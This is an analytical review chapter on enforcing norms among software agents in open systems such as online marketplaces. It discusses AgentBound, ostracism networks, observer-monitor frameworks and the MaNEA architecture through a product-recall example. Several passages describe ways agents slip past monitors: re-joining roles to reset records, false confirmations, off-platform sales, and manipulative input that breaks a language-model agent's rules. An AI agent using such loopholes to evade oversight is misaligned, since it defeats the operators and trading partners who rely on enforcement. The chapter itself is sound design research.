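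For example, a merchant might permit its agent to refund up to 100 euros but require a manager's approval above 60. A refund of 80 euros would go to the manager. AgentBound would deny a refund of 120 euros even if the manager approved it, because an approval cannot extend the agent's permissions.

Kaul and colleagues assume that the check takes place before any consequential action reaches an outside system. A merchant can arrange this for its own agent, since it controls the software that carries out the tool calls. The check has to cover every tool, because an agent with a web browser might issue a refund through the shop's website instead. The marketplace cannot install AgentBound in Birch's shop and can check only the requests that arrive at its own interface, as an AMELI governor does. Rule engines of this kind therefore satisfy the premise about the channel mainly for an agent's owner,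 and much less well for the operator of an open system.

The rules must still exist in advance. Kaul and colleagues count incomplete rules among the weaknesses that an attacker could exploit to make an agent do something its owner has authorised but does not want. Their review option reduces this problem because the owner can refer a class of doubtful actions to a person without deciding each case beforehand. That person can also approve useful exceptions to a policy. Review takes time, as the postal service's inspections do, and a manager who reviews hundreds of refunds a day may not read them closely.

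A check on a tool call can compare 80 euros with a limit of 60, but it cannot establish from the call alone whether the customer's toaster arrived broken. Violations are even harder to recognise when the effects of an action unfold over time. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixed design for agents that control robots. One component blocks unauthorised actions, another monitors the actions that go ahead, and a third tries to recover when something goes wrong. The paper relates these components to the distinction in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*.

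In 1,000 simulated trials, the system intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, so about one in 26 got through even though the design checks every action. When conditions changed during an action, the system reduced the rate at which actions continued unsafely from 100 to 22.2 per cent. Other designs checked actions beforehand equally well but detected no violations once an action was under way, whereas the new system detected 61.3 per cent. These figures come from the designers' own simulation and may not carry over to real robots. They suggest that an operator needs to monitor actions under way as well as check them beforehand, especially where an action, unlike a rejected message, can leave physical damage.

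Bandara and colleagues want the agent itself to consult a set of rules before every consequential action and then proceed, correct its plan or ask a human, rather than have the rules act mainly as an external filter. They report that this made compliance more consistent and robust in their case studies. They concede that a language model can reach different decisions about the same action on different runs, that it does not retain the rules between sessions, and that manipulative input can lead it to break them. A merchant could compensate by adding an external check. The marketplace could recommend both measures to its sellers, but it could not see which sellers had adopted them.

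## Who watches and who punishes

Criado and colleagues sort designs for sanction-based enforcement by who watches for violations: the other party to the deal, the wider society of agents, or the platform. Ordinary agents have to do more under some of these designs than others, which matters most where many agents do not know the norms.

### Judgement by the partner

Suppose a buyer's agent pays Birch for a new toaster and receives a used one. If partners enforce the norms, the buyer's agent judges the deal itself and may stop buying from Birch or start a grievance procedure before an arbiter. The platform doesn't have to watch the deal, and the buyer usually has the best evidence because they have the toaster.

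Punishing a partner can require breaking the norm being enforced. Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009), in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, trace this problem to early simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by letting the other down, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The players could not choose their partners, so a victim could retaliate only by refusing to cooperate in a later round. If cooperation is the norm, this refusal violates it, and the two may never cooperate again.

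Later researchers gave the players a separate opportunity to punish. But if punishing leaves the punisher worse off, each player would rather leave it to the others. A further norm that obliges agents to punish offenders would itself need enforcement, like the norm on inspections in the Spanish transplant example.

Buyers on a marketplace can go elsewhere, so they need not retaliate in kind. But they have no reason to enforce a norm when its violation suits them, as it may suit someone who gets a recalled kettle at half price. The confirmation norm has no trading partner to enforce it, because sellers owe the message to the platform.

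### Exclusion by the society

Agents that observe a deal from outside can form an opinion of the participants and pass it on, which gives a seller a reason to treat even a one-time buyer well. Criado and colleagues also mention designs in which the society excludes offenders, and one in which agents express contempt or disgust at a violation and the offender responds with simulated shame. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues remark that software agents feel no embarrassment and usually do not care for money, but that they need other agents to achieve their goals. Their own method, ostracism, exploits this dependence.

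The agents in their model form a network with fixed links. To deal with an agent that is not its neighbour, an agent has to find a path through intermediaries, each of which decides whom to put it in touch with next. Members can act against violators in four ways:

- *Avoiding:* an agent refuses to deal with a known violator.
- *Informing:* the victim of a violation discloses the record of the deal to the intermediaries on the path.
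- *Blocking:* an intermediary gives a known violator no further contacts.
- *Protecting:* an intermediary leaves known violators out of the contacts it gives to others.

Both parties sign the record, and encryption lets only agents on the path verify it. An agent therefore gains nothing by inventing a deal or spreading the record more widely.

If every agent does all four things, a violator can offend at most once through each of its neighbours. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues prove that the total number of violations then cannot exceed twice the number of links. A network of 100 agents with ten neighbours each has 500 links, so it can have at most 1,000 violations, however long the system runs.

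In an open system some agents will not cooperate, so the researchers also ran 552,960 simulations with 10 to 200 agents. Violators and enforcers each made up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the agents. Violators tried to break the norm as often as possible. Enforcers always avoided known violators, and in some runs they also informed, blocked or protected. Any remaining agents were "meek": they obeyed the norm but dealt with anyone, passed anyone on and reported nothing. The researchers measured the percentage of each violator's potential interactions that ended in a violation.

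| Change in the simulated society | Average fall in the violation rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Enforcers increase from 10 to 30 per cent | 8.8 |
| Enforcers increase from 30 to 50 per cent | 9.0 |
| Enforcers also protect | 7.4 |
| Enforcers also block | 3.1 |
| Enforcers also inform | 0.3 |
| The network is random instead of a tree | 13.4 |

A tree, in which exactly one path connects any two agents, was the worst of the four kinds of network. The proof gives a tree a low ceiling on violations because it has few links. A tree of 100 agents has 99 links, so its ceiling is 198 violations. But the ceiling applies only if every agent enforces the norm, and in the simulations no more than half did.

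The model assumes that all agents know the norm and can easily tell when somebody has broken it. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest applications such as a file-sharing network that forbids files of more than 100 megabytes. A norm-unaware agent cannot do any of the four things on the list, because it cannot identify violators. At best it behaves like a meek agent. Cutting the share of enforcers from 50 to 10 per cent raised the violation rate by almost 18 points. The effect would probably be worse on a marketplace, because meek agents always obey the norm, whereas Elm's pricing script obeys it only by accident.

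A merchant could add the missing abilities to its agent, but every other merchant would have to do the same. Criado and colleagues consider this the main drawback of enforcement by partners or by society. The infrastructure offers no support, so the agents' programmers have to build the monitoring and the response. Even if the platform supplies arbiters, an agent still has to detect the violation and take part in the dispute. With 200 merchants and 30 norms, the programmers might have to write 6,000 checks, whereas the platform would need 30, and a change to one norm would mean updating 200 programs. The platform could publish a library of ready-made checks, but it could not make other people's agents use it.

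### Observers and monitors

If the platform watches for violations, agents need no abilities beyond those they use to trade. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues view enforcement as a way to leave violators worse off than if they had complied, which requires somebody to recognise the violation first. Their framework, as Criado and colleagues describe it, overhears every message that agents exchange and divides the work between two layers. Observers in the lower layer look for "states of interest", facts that bear on whether a norm has become active, been fulfilled, been violated or expired. They report these to monitors in the upper layer, which do all the reasoning about norms.

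Applied to the confirmation norm for the recalled kettle, the framework would work roughly like this:

1. On Monday at nine, an observer overhears the recall announcement and reports it. The monitor concludes that every seller now owes a confirmation.
2. Before noon, an observer reports a confirmation from Alder's agent, and the monitor marks that obligation as fulfilled.
3. On Wednesday at nine, an observer reports that 48 hours have passed. The monitor has received no report of a confirmation from Birch, Cedar, Dogwood or Elm, so it records four violations.

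The observers have to recognise a confirmation, but they don't need to know that anyone is required to send one. The sellers contribute only their ordinary messages, so the framework monitors Elm's script as closely as Birch's agent.

The monitor's verdict is only as reliable as the reports it receives. *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution* (Meneguzzi et al., 2009) uses the same division of labour for aerospace contracts, whose signatories explicitly entrust the observers with reporting events accurately. This gives the signatories some assurance that the system reports a violation if and only if one has occurred. A few companies negotiating a contract can agree on observers they all trust, but a merchant joining an existing marketplace has to accept the observers already in place.

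Criado and colleagues criticise the framework of Modgil and colleagues mainly on practical grounds. Overhearing means processing every message, even those irrelevant to any norm. If 50 of a marketplace's 10,000 daily messages concern recalls, the observers must also process the other 9,950. Criado and colleagues prefer a system in which each component subscribes to the kinds of event it needs, which they say noticeably reduces traffic. They also find no explanation of how the observers and monitors could divide into several coordinated units as conditions change. Adding observers would not relieve an overloaded monitor, because the monitors do all the reasoning.

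### Norms that spread between activities

Much of a marketplace's business spans several activities. A buyer and a seller negotiate in one, the buyer pays in another, and the seller arranges delivery in a third. An event in one activity can create an obligation in the next, so the enforcement software has to carry norms between them.

*A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies* describes one solution, a shared store that works like a blackboard. It holds the messages sent so far and every obligation, permission and prohibition in force. Governors like those in AMELI write their agents' messages to the store, and a single "institutional agent" applies a set of rules to its contents to produce the next state. In the paper's example, when a buyer accepts an offer of a car for 1,200, a rule adds an obligation to pay 1,200 in the payment scene. A rule can combine facts from any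 activity because they are all in the same store.

The drawback is that every activity depends on that store. Like a central coordinator in law-governed interaction, it can become congested, and a delay there holds up negotiations as well as payments. *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, 2011) adds that nothing in a centralised system works if the store is out of reach. A distributed system loses its functions gradually as parts of it fail.

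*Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* (Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues, 2007) proposes a "normative structure" in which each activity has its own small store, called a normative scene, that holds only that activity's messages and norms. Normative transitions connect the scenes, and each transition contains one rule for adding a norm to a scene or removing one.

Their example is a client, Jules, who owes £400 for 350 kilograms of copper. Rod acts as both accountant and warehouse manager.

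1. Jules informs Rod that he has paid. The payment scene records the message and the time.
2. The payment scene signals the change to the transition that links payment to delivery.
3. The transition requests the details and compares them with its rule, which applies when a client has a duty to report a payment and has reported it.
4. The rule matches, so the transition instructs the delivery scene to add an obligation for Rod to inform Jules that the copper has been delivered.

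In the example, the delivery scene already prohibits Rod from delivering anything to Jules, so a new obligation to deliver the 350 kilograms of copper to Jules would make Rod violate a norm whatever he did. Gaertner and colleagues show that checking in advance whether agents could ever bring about such a conflict is intractable, so the scene resolves conflicts as they arise. Before it adds the obligation, it attaches an exception for this delivery to the prohibition. Rod must then deliver the copper but still may not deliver anything else to Jules. If the prohibition had covered only this delivery, the scene would have deleted it.

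This method always favours the obligation, which could be dangerous. Suppose the marketplace also banned shipping recalled kettles, and a buyer's payment for one arrived after the ban. The scene would add an obligation to ship the kettle and exempt that buyer from the ban. Gaertner and colleagues note that a designer can restrict obligations instead, but a marketplace would probably want to decide case by case.

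*A Distributed Architecture for Norm Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Vasconcelos, extends AMELI to run structures of this kind. Each visiting agent still has a governor, and each activity has a scene manager that stores its norms and resolves conflicts. New components called normative managers hold the transition rules. When a scene manager accepts a message that changes the norms, it notifies only the normative managers subscribed to that kind of change. If a rule applies, the normative manager sends the resulting norm to the other activity's scene manager, which passes it to the agents concerned through their governors.

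A designer may assign all the rules to one normative manager or give each rule its own manager. A single manager partly recreates the bottleneck, so García-Camino and colleagues recommend several for large systems. In either case, one agent's message can create an obligation for another agent outside the conversation, whereas law-governed interaction would need a coordinator to do this.

The main limitation, as Criado and colleagues point out, is that normative structures govern only what agents say to each other, not their other actions or the resulting states of affairs. In the copper example, Rod's obligation is to send a message saying that he has delivered the copper, so he can fulfil it while the copper is still in his warehouse. Vasconcelos and colleagues explicitly assume that every action either is a message or can be represented by one, as when an agent truthfully reports what it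 has done. They also assume that agents are able to comply. Both assumptions may not hold in a marketplace of strangers. Birch's agent might lie about a delivery, and Dogwood's agent could not send its confirmation without its merchant's approval.

The structures also manage norms more than they enforce them. Vasconcelos and colleagues define violations but assume no means of control beyond regimentation, so they prescribe no consequence when an agent ignores a norm that is not regimented.

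### Four requirements, and some that are missing

From the weaknesses of these and other designs, Criado and colleagues derive four requirements for an architecture that enforces norms in open systems.

- *Automatic enforcement.* The architecture must detect violations and apply remedies, so that agents can rely on it to sanction dishonest partners. It must also tell norm-aware agents when they or others have violated a norm.
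- *General norms.* It must cover other actions and states of affairs as well as messages, including norms that depend on what several agents do independently.
- *Norms that change at runtime.* It must cope with new norms, including norms about activities that nobody had defined when the system started.
- *Distribution and robustness.* It must spread the work over several components, operate quickly and be unlikely to fail.

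The first requirement keeps a role for the society. A buyer's agent that learns of Birch's violations may refuse to deal with Birch in future, even if it didn't discover them itself. The fourth requirement rules out the shared store, and the second rules out normative structures in their original form. Vasconcelos and colleagues also don't meet the third requirement, because they explicitly leave aside how rules change.

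The most obvious omission from this useful list is conflict resolution, which García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Vasconcelos had listed as a requirement for their own architecture. Two of the four requirements make conflicts more harmful. If the marketplace can add norms at any time, it can ban the shipping of kettles while an older norm still obliges sellers to ship whatever buyers have paid for. If enforcement is automatic, the platform will then fine every seller with a paid kettle order, whether or not the seller ships it.

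The four requirements also leave out the cost of monitoring. The fourth calls for efficiency, but even a fast architecture may be unable to watch everything. In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi give the operator a fixed budget and a set of possible monitors, each of which costs money to deploy and can determine the state of only part of the environment. The operator has to choose where to put them. On the marketplace, a monitor that reads order messages costs little, while one that verifies the condition of used toasters needs a warehouse and staff. The requirements don't help the operator decide whether to pay for the warehouse or leave that norm unmonitored.

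The requirements also do little to protect agents from the enforcer. Agents should be able to trust the platform to sanction dishonest partners, but the list does not mention wrongful sanctions or a right of appeal. Nor does it limit what the platform may read. Ostracism lets only the agents on a path verify the record of a deal, whereas a platform that reads all messages also learns every merchant's negotiating position. This would be especially worrying if the platform also sold kettles.

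Finally, notices of violations, like DynaCROM's messages about norms, help only agents that can process them. Elm's script can't, so it would keep selling kettles and incurring a 500-euro fine for each one until its merchant happened to look at the account.

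## A two-layer architecture that enforces norms at runtime

Criado and colleagues designed an architecture to meet four requirements they had set, and presented it without measurements at a workshop in 2011. Criado Pacheco revised and tested it in the thesis she defended in November 2012, where it is called MaNEA, short for Magentix2 Norm-Enforcing Architecture. Magentix2 is the agent platform it runs on. In *MaNEA*, Criado Pacheco, Argente Villaplana and colleagues (2013) describe a version that adapts to systems of different sizes and evaluate its efficiency experimentally.

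MaNEA has two layers. In the upper layer, the Norm Manager tracks which norms are active. In the lower layer, the Norm Enforcer identifies the agents those norms bind, monitors for the relevant actions, and sanctions or rewards the agents. The agents need no code for tracking or enforcing norms.

### Events and subscriptions

Magentix2 hosts organisations whose members may come from different makers. Its Organization Management System, or OMS, keeps the register of roles and norms. Agents ask the OMS for a role or give one up, and the OMS can also force an agent out of a role. The OMS can add and delete norms while the system is running. After each of these changes it publishes an event, which is a short record with four parts:

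⟨Type, Time, Origin, Data⟩

Origin is the agent or component that generated the event. The platform's own code generates events that could occur in any application, while agents and other programs generate application-specific events. When Alder's agent confirmed that the kettle was off sale, the event might have been ⟨offSaleConfirmed, Monday 11:30, Alder, product(kettle)⟩.

To subscribe to events, a component sends a template to the Trace Manager. The template specifies an event type, an origin, which may be blank, and data, which may include variables. An event matches if it has the specified type, comes from the specified origin (if one is given), and contains all the template's data once the variables have values. The template ⟨offSaleConfirmed, −, product(P)⟩ matches a confirmation from any seller about any product. Subscribers receive only the events they requested, and security policies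 determine who may receive which events.

Templates have no slot for the time, so a component cannot subscribe to "nine on Wednesday". The marketplace would need a clock program that publishes an event at each deadline.

### From a norm to a power

A norm in MaNEA has the same seven parts as in the recall example, but its activation condition, expiry condition and regulated action are all event templates. The design leaves out permissions because it treats everything as permitted unless a norm forbids it. The confirmation norm would contain these templates:

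| Part | Template |
|---|---|
| Activation condition (A) | ⟨recallAnnounced, platform, product(P)⟩ |
| Expiry condition (E) | ⟨deadlineReached, platform, product(P)⟩ |
| Regulated action (C) | ⟨offSaleConfirmed, −, product(P)⟩ |

The activation and expiry templates should name the platform as the origin. Criado Pacheco leaves the origin blank in her examples, so any agent that can publish such an event could start or end a duty.

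When an event matches the activation condition, the Norm Manager fills in the variables and creates a norm instance. The instance no longer needs an activation condition, so it has six parts:

⟨D, T, E′, C′, S′, R′⟩

The marks show that the variables now have values. An instance still applies to a whole role, and the Norm Enforcer has to deal with individual agents. For each agent in the role it creates what the design calls a power, meaning the platform's control over that agent under that instance:

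⟨D, T, AgentID, C, S, R, W⟩

AgentID is the agent's name. The thesis drops the separate slot for the name and writes it into C as the origin of the event. W, the watch condition, records whether the regulated action has occurred and starts as false. With 200 sellers and two simultaneous recalls, the single confirmation norm produces two instances and 400 powers.

### The two control loops

Both components take events from a queue one at a time. The Norm Manager reacts to four kinds:

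- *A new norm.* It adds the norm to its list and subscribes to the activation event.
- *An activation event.* It creates an instance, unless an identical one is already active. It then subscribes to the instance's expiry event and announces the instance. (The workshop paper's pseudocode subscribes to the activation event again at this point, but the accompanying text and the thesis both have the expiry event.)
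- *An expiry event.* It removes the instance, cancels the subscription and announces the expiry.
- *The deletion of a norm.* It removes the norm and all its instances, and announces that each instance has ended through deletion.

The Norm Enforcer subscribes to these announcements and to the events that the OMS publishes about roles. Its response depends on whether the norm is an obligation or a prohibition.

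| Event | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| An instance begins, or an agent takes on the role | Create a power and subscribe to the action | Create a power and subscribe to the action |
| The agent performs the action | Reward the agent and remove the power | Sanction the agent, set W to true and keep the power |
| The instance expires | Sanction the agent if its power remains | Reward the agent if W is still false |
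| The agent leaves the role voluntarily | Sanction the agent if its power remains | Remove the power |
| The OMS expels the agent from the role | Remove the power | Remove the power |
| The OMS deletes the norm | Remove the power | Remove the power |

W makes a difference only for prohibitions, because the power for an obligation disappears as soon as the agent fulfils it. The sanction depends on the application. Criado Pacheco suggests expelling the agent, leaving the punishment to other agents, or lowering a seller's public rating, as eBay does. After applying any sanction or reward the norm prescribes, the Norm Enforcer publishes an event with the norm's identifier and the agent's name, even if the norm prescribes neither.

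In her worked example, a supervisor agent on an assembly line starts an audit of the assembling task, and a norm obliges the robots to report their performance before the audit ends. One robot reports a performance of 0.45, and the Norm Enforcer rewards it. The other reports its cost instead. This report does not match the template, so the Norm Enforcer never receives it and, when the audit ends, sanctions the robot as if it had reported nothing. Neither the supervisor nor the auditor that collects the figures contains code for enforcing the norm.

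### One recall, hour by hour

Suppose the marketplace runs MaNEA and recalls a hairdryer at nine on a Monday morning. The same 48-hour confirmation norm and sales ban apply as for the kettle. Birch, Elm, Fir, Hazel and Juniper are sellers at the time, and Larch joins later. Elm's pricing script still has no code for recalls, but Elm does not stock the hairdryer.

| Hour | Event | Response of the Norm Enforcer |
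|---|---|---|
| 0 | The platform announces the recall | Creates two powers for each of the five sellers |
| 1 | Birch confirms | Gives Birch one reputation point |
| 6 | Birch sells a hairdryer | Fines Birch 500 euros |
| 10 | Fir confirms | Gives Fir one reputation point |
| 15 | Birch sells another hairdryer | Fines Birch 500 euros again |
| 20 | Hazel gives up the seller role | Fines Hazel 50 euros and removes both powers |
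| 30 | The platform expels Juniper for fraud | Removes both powers without a sanction |
| 40 | Larch becomes a seller | Creates two powers for Larch |
| 47 | Larch confirms | Gives Larch one reputation point |
| 48 | The clock program publishes the deadline | Fines Elm 50 euros |

Birch earns a point for a false confirmation, but the sales ban offsets this. The ban stays in force after the first sale, so Birch is penalized for each hairdryer it sells.

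Hazel cannot avoid the duty by leaving, but the rule is strict because it applies even though Hazel still had 28 hours to confirm. A merchant closing its shop for honest reasons would pay the same fine unless its agent confirmed first. Juniper avoids a 50-euro fine but is hardly better off, because it has lost the seller role.

Larch has only eight hours to confirm, but neither control loop notifies it of the deadline. The Norm Manager announced the instance at hour 0, and the Norm Enforcer creates Larch's powers without notifying Larch. A newcomer can ask the OMS about the organisation, but the Norm Manager holds the list of active instances, and the design describes no way to query that list. Larch's agent could be fully norm-aware and still miss the deadline. The marketplace should therefore send new sellers a list of their current duties.

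If the platform discovers at hour 45 that it has recalled the wrong model and deletes the confirmation norm, Elm pays nothing and Larch's message at hour 47 earns nothing. Birch and Fir keep their points. Hazel has already paid for violating the norm, and the control loops do not reverse earlier sanctions, so the platform would have to refund Hazel separately. The sales ban is a different norm and stays in force until the platform lifts the recall or deletes the ban too.

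### Gaps in the printed algorithms

The trace follows the text's description of the design. An engineer who copied the pseudocode would run into several problems that Criado Pacheco does not discuss.

The most serious problem concerns identifiers. An instance has the same identifier as its norm, so all instances of a norm share one. When an instance expires, the Norm Enforcer uses that identifier to find the powers to remove. Suppose the platform had also recalled a toaster at hour 24. At hour 48 the hairdryer's deadline would end the toaster duties as well, and sellers that had not yet confirmed the toaster would pay their fines 24 hours early. According to the text, only powers created from the expired instance should be removed, so an engineer would need to give each instance its own identifier.

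Fast agents could also lose credit for their confirmations. After the recall announcement, the Norm Manager must create the instance and announce it before the Norm Enforcer can subscribe to each seller's confirmation. If Fir's agent replied within a few milliseconds, its confirmation might arrive before the Norm Enforcer subscribed. The control loops have no step for recovering earlier events, so Fir would pay a fine at hour 48 despite being the first to comply. The platform could delay the announcement to sellers until the subscriptions were in place, or check its records before imposing a fine.

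A seller could benefit from leaving and rejoining, because the Norm Enforcer creates new powers for every agent that takes on a role. Fir could confirm, leave, return and confirm again to collect a second reputation point. Birch could leave and return after its two sales. Its new power for the sales ban would have W set to false, so when the platform lifted the recall, the Norm Enforcer would publish an event recording that Birch had fulfilled the ban. To prevent this, the platform would have to keep a seller's record after the seller leaves.

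### What each kind of agent receives

The Norm Enforcer treats norm-aware and norm-unaware agents identically. It uses information about an agent's roles and actions, but not its beliefs or goals. Elm's script can therefore participate in a system whose norms it cannot represent, which is what Criado and colleagues mean by supporting agents without normative reasoning. This support mainly helps Elm's trading partners, who can rely on the platform to respond when Elm violates a norm.

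The OMS also notifies norm-aware agents when norms are added or deleted, and the Norm Manager notifies them when norm instances begin and end. If the platform's security policies allow it, a buyer's agent can subscribe to sanction events and avoid sellers that appear in them, in which case Birch would lose customers as well as 1,000 euros.

But these events are not very informative. A sanction event contains only the norm and the agent, so a buyer cannot tell whether a seller missed the deadline for a hairdryer or a toaster. Hazel's early departure and Elm's silence produce the same entry. When the platform lifts the recall, the Norm Enforcer also publishes events stating that Elm, Fir and Larch fulfilled the sales ban, even though Elm never stocked the product. A buyer's agent that counted such events as signs of honesty would overrate inactive sellers.

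Criado Pacheco also built a prototype of her n-BDI agent for Magentix2, to show how a norm-aware agent might use the information. The prototype receives norms from the OMS, selects those that apply to its roles, and decides which active instances to obey. It gives higher priority to plans that achieve what a norm requires and lower priority to plans that lead to something a norm forbids. Its decision rule is much simpler than the one in the n-BDI design. As printed, the rule rejects a norm only if the sanction matches one of the agent's own goals, so the prototype would accept almost any norm. An agent like Birch's, which compares profits with fines, would need a different rule.

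### Norms that MaNEA can and cannot express

MaNEA can enforce norms that depend on the independent actions of several agents, such as the rule against changing a price within a minute of a rival's change. Controllers in law-governed interaction could not enforce that rule locally. A price change activates a prohibition on further changes to that product's price, which a clock event ends a minute later. If Birch's agent copies Alder's price cut within that minute, the Norm Enforcer receives the event and fines Birch.

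But the prohibition also binds Alder. The norm's seven parts have no equivalent for the word "rival", and an instance covers everyone in the target role, including the seller whose action created it. Alder would therefore pay a fine for correcting a typing error ten seconds after the first change.

The same feature causes much more trouble when an obligation is meant for only one agent. Suppose a buyer pays Birch for order 17, and a norm obliges sellers to ship what buyers have paid for. The payment activates the norm, and the Norm Enforcer creates a power for every seller, so each seller must ship order 17. When the deadline passes, the Norm Enforcer sanctions every seller that has not shipped it. On a marketplace with 200 sellers, Birch's sale would lead to 199 wrongful sanctions even if Birch shipped on time.

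An operator could avoid this by creating a role for each order. When the payment arrived, the platform would give Birch the role "shipper of order 17", register a norm for that role, and then publish the norm's activation event. Magentix2 allows new roles and norms at runtime, so this should work, but a marketplace with 1,000 orders a day would need 1,000 extra roles and norms. Changing the design so that a norm could take its target's name from the activation event would be simpler. Prohibitions rarely have this problem, because only an agent that performs the forbidden action receives a sanction.

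The architecture also has difficulty with actions outside the platform. A power matches only events whose origin is the agent it binds. The platform handles orders, so it can record Birch's acceptance of an order as Birch's event. A private sale by e-mail generates no event unless Birch's agent publishes one, which it has no reason to do. If a buyer or a safety inspector found out about the sale and published an event, it would have the wrong origin and would not match. Criado and colleagues leave violations beyond the institution's boundaries to future work.

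They do the same with ambiguous norms. "Describe goods accurately" cannot serve as a template, because no type of event corresponds to an inaccurate description. The marketplace could ask a staff member to judge each complaint and let MaNEA impose the fine, provided a program republished the verdict as an event under the seller's name. The Norm Enforcer would then carry out the staff's decisions without being able to check them. Criado Pacheco proposes replacing the fixed control loops with enforcers that are themselves agents, which would reason under uncertainty and negotiate with the parties about whether a violation had occurred and who was responsible. She lists this as a future direction and did not build it.

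The requirement for norms that change at runtime is easier to satisfy. The OMS can add and delete norms at any moment, and agents can publish new types of event. However, only later events can trigger a new norm. If the marketplace decided at hour 5 that sellers must also offer refunds for recalled hairdryers, the platform would have to publish the recall announcement again, because the original came before the new norm. Republishing it is safe while the earlier duties are still active, because the Norm Manager does not duplicate active instances.

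### Dividing the work

A system starts with one Norm Manager. When its queue of events is nearly full, it can create a copy of itself that accepts new norms in its place. A Norm Manager with no norms left can shut down, unless it is the last one accepting new norms. Criado and colleagues call this a preliminary solution.

The method stops new norms from adding to a Norm Manager's load, but it does not reduce the load from existing ones. If hundreds of recalls overwhelmed the queue, the original Norm Manager would still have to process them all, because they all arise under its existing norms. The copy would do nothing until somebody registered a new norm. The method also provides no backup, so if a Norm Manager crashed, the system would stop recognising when that manager's norms began and ended.

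The lower layer is easier to divide because each power concerns a single agent. Each Norm Enforcer can take charge of certain roles or agents, so the marketplace might assign 50 sellers to each of four Norm Enforcers. Norm Enforcers can also copy and delete themselves as demand changes. The design does not specify how a Norm Enforcer would transfer its existing powers to a copy.

### Counting messages

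Criado Pacheco compared the number of messages MaNEA needs with the numbers for two designs based on overhearing. In a centralised design by Cardoso and Oliveira, agents report every action to a single component. The other is the framework of Modgil and colleagues, with its observers and monitors. For one obligation, her formulas come to:

| Design | Messages |
|---|---|
| Cardoso and Oliveira | *m* + *f* + *v* |
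| Modgil and colleagues | *m* + 3 + *a* + *x* + *c* + *f* + *v* |
| MaNEA | 1 + (3 + *t*)*a* + 3*e* + 3*f* + 2*v* |

Here *m* is the total number of actions by all agents, relevant or not. The norm becomes active *a* times, and its instances expire *e* times. Agents fulfil it *f* times and violate it *v* times, and *t* agents have the target role. In the framework of Modgil and colleagues, *x* is the number of times any version of the expiry event occurs, and *c* is the number of times any version of the required action occurs. Both include versions that match no active instance, because the observers report those too.

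Suppose the marketplace has 200 sellers, and 20,000 actions take place there in two days. It announces one recall, which 150 sellers confirm and 50 ignore. The centralised design needs 20,200 messages, and the framework of Modgil and colleagues needs 20,355. MaNEA needs 757, of which 200 are subscriptions to the individual sellers' confirmations.

MaNEA's advantage disappears if norms become active often enough. If the total number of actions stays the same, each further recall of this kind adds 756 messages in MaNEA but only 200 in the centralised design. With 36 recalls in the two days, the centralised design would need slightly fewer messages.

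No data existed on how often norms become active in practice, so Criado Pacheco used simulations. The basic simulation had 100 agents, 10 roles and 20 norms. In each of 100 rounds, every agent chose at random from 100 actions, each with 10 variants. The norms referred to 60 of these actions. She then varied one feature at a time, sometimes adjusting another to match.

| What changed | When MaNEA needed fewer messages |
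|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Always |
| Number of possible actions | Above 60 |
| Number of norms, with actions in proportion | Always |
| Variants of each action | Above 7 |
| Number of agents, with variants in proportion | Always |
| Number of roles | Above 3, compared with Modgil and colleagues |

The result for actions follows from the design, because with 60 or fewer possible actions, norms covered all of them and subscribing to relevant events no longer filtered anything out. Criado Pacheco recommends overhearing, or preferably regimentation, for systems this heavily regulated.

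The result for agents has limited generality because the number of variants rose with the number of agents, which kept each variant about equally common. If 500 sellers all used the same few types of message, norms would become active more often, and each activation would require more subscriptions. MaNEA's overhead could then grow faster than the number of sellers, whereas the overhead of reporting every action grows only in proportion to that number.

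The formula for MaNEA also counts only one message for delivering an event and none for telling publishers which events to transmit. If every event had to reach the Trace Manager before it could be filtered, much of the saving would disappear.

These simulations measured only message traffic. All the agents acted at random, so none could respond to a sanction, and the results do not show whether MaNEA improves compliance. The simulations also left out processing time and detection errors. They support only the claim that, when norms concern a small share of a busy system's actions, enforcing them through subscriptions can take fewer messages than enforcing them through overhearing.

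### A later design with flexible deadlines

*NC4OMAS* (Chebout, Mokhati and Badri, 2022) proposes a related design for systems that divide their agents into groups. Each group has a norm manager, a norm instantiator and a norm enforcer, agents whose tasks are similar to those of MaNEA's components. The norms are if-then rules for a program called JESS. The example rule forbids authors to submit a paper to a conference after the deadline.

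The monitoring uses AspectJ, an extension of the Java programming language that can insert code wherever a program performs a chosen operation, such as a request for a role. The monitor can therefore detect the request without the agent sending an extra message. This suits agents whose Java code runs on the operator's machines. A marketplace could use it in its own software, but not in a merchant's program on another computer.

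Chebout and colleagues let the operator extend a deadline at runtime if the system has not reached the intended state. In the kettle recall, an extension to 72 hours would have saved Cedar, whose agent confirmed at hour 71. The platform in MaNEA can achieve the same result by postponing the deadline event. Chebout and colleagues' approach is otherwise less flexible, because the designer has to create all the norms before the system starts.

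The two designs also treat agents that leave differently. In NC4OMAS a norm stops applying when an agent gives up its role, whether or not the agent has complied. Hazel would owe nothing after hour 20, and Elm's merchant could avoid the fine by withdrawing its script at hour 47 and returning after the deadline. Chebout and colleagues were still developing the software when they published the design, and they report no experiments.

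## Monitoring that is incomplete or done by the agents themselves

MaNEA misses sales that merchants arrange by private e-mail, but much of the early literature assumed that monitors could observe everything relevant to a norm. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) dropped that assumption and analysed what a monitor can establish when it cannot observe everything.

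### What a monitor can distinguish

Bulling and colleagues model each possible history of a system as a "run", and a norm as the set of runs that it allows. The monitor narrows the possibilities to the runs that fit its observations. It reports a violation if all of these runs break the norm, and compliance if none of them does. If only some break it, the monitor cannot determine whether the norm was violated, a result they call "indifference".

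Suppose the marketplace can observe orders on its own site but not private e-mail, and a seller can do one of three things with a recalled kettle.

| What the seller does | What the monitor considers possible | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sells it on the platform | A sale on the platform | Violation |
| Sells it by e-mail | A sale by e-mail, or no sale | Indifference |
| Keeps it | A sale by e-mail, or no sale | Indifference |

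The monitor misses the private sale, and it cannot clear the honest seller either.

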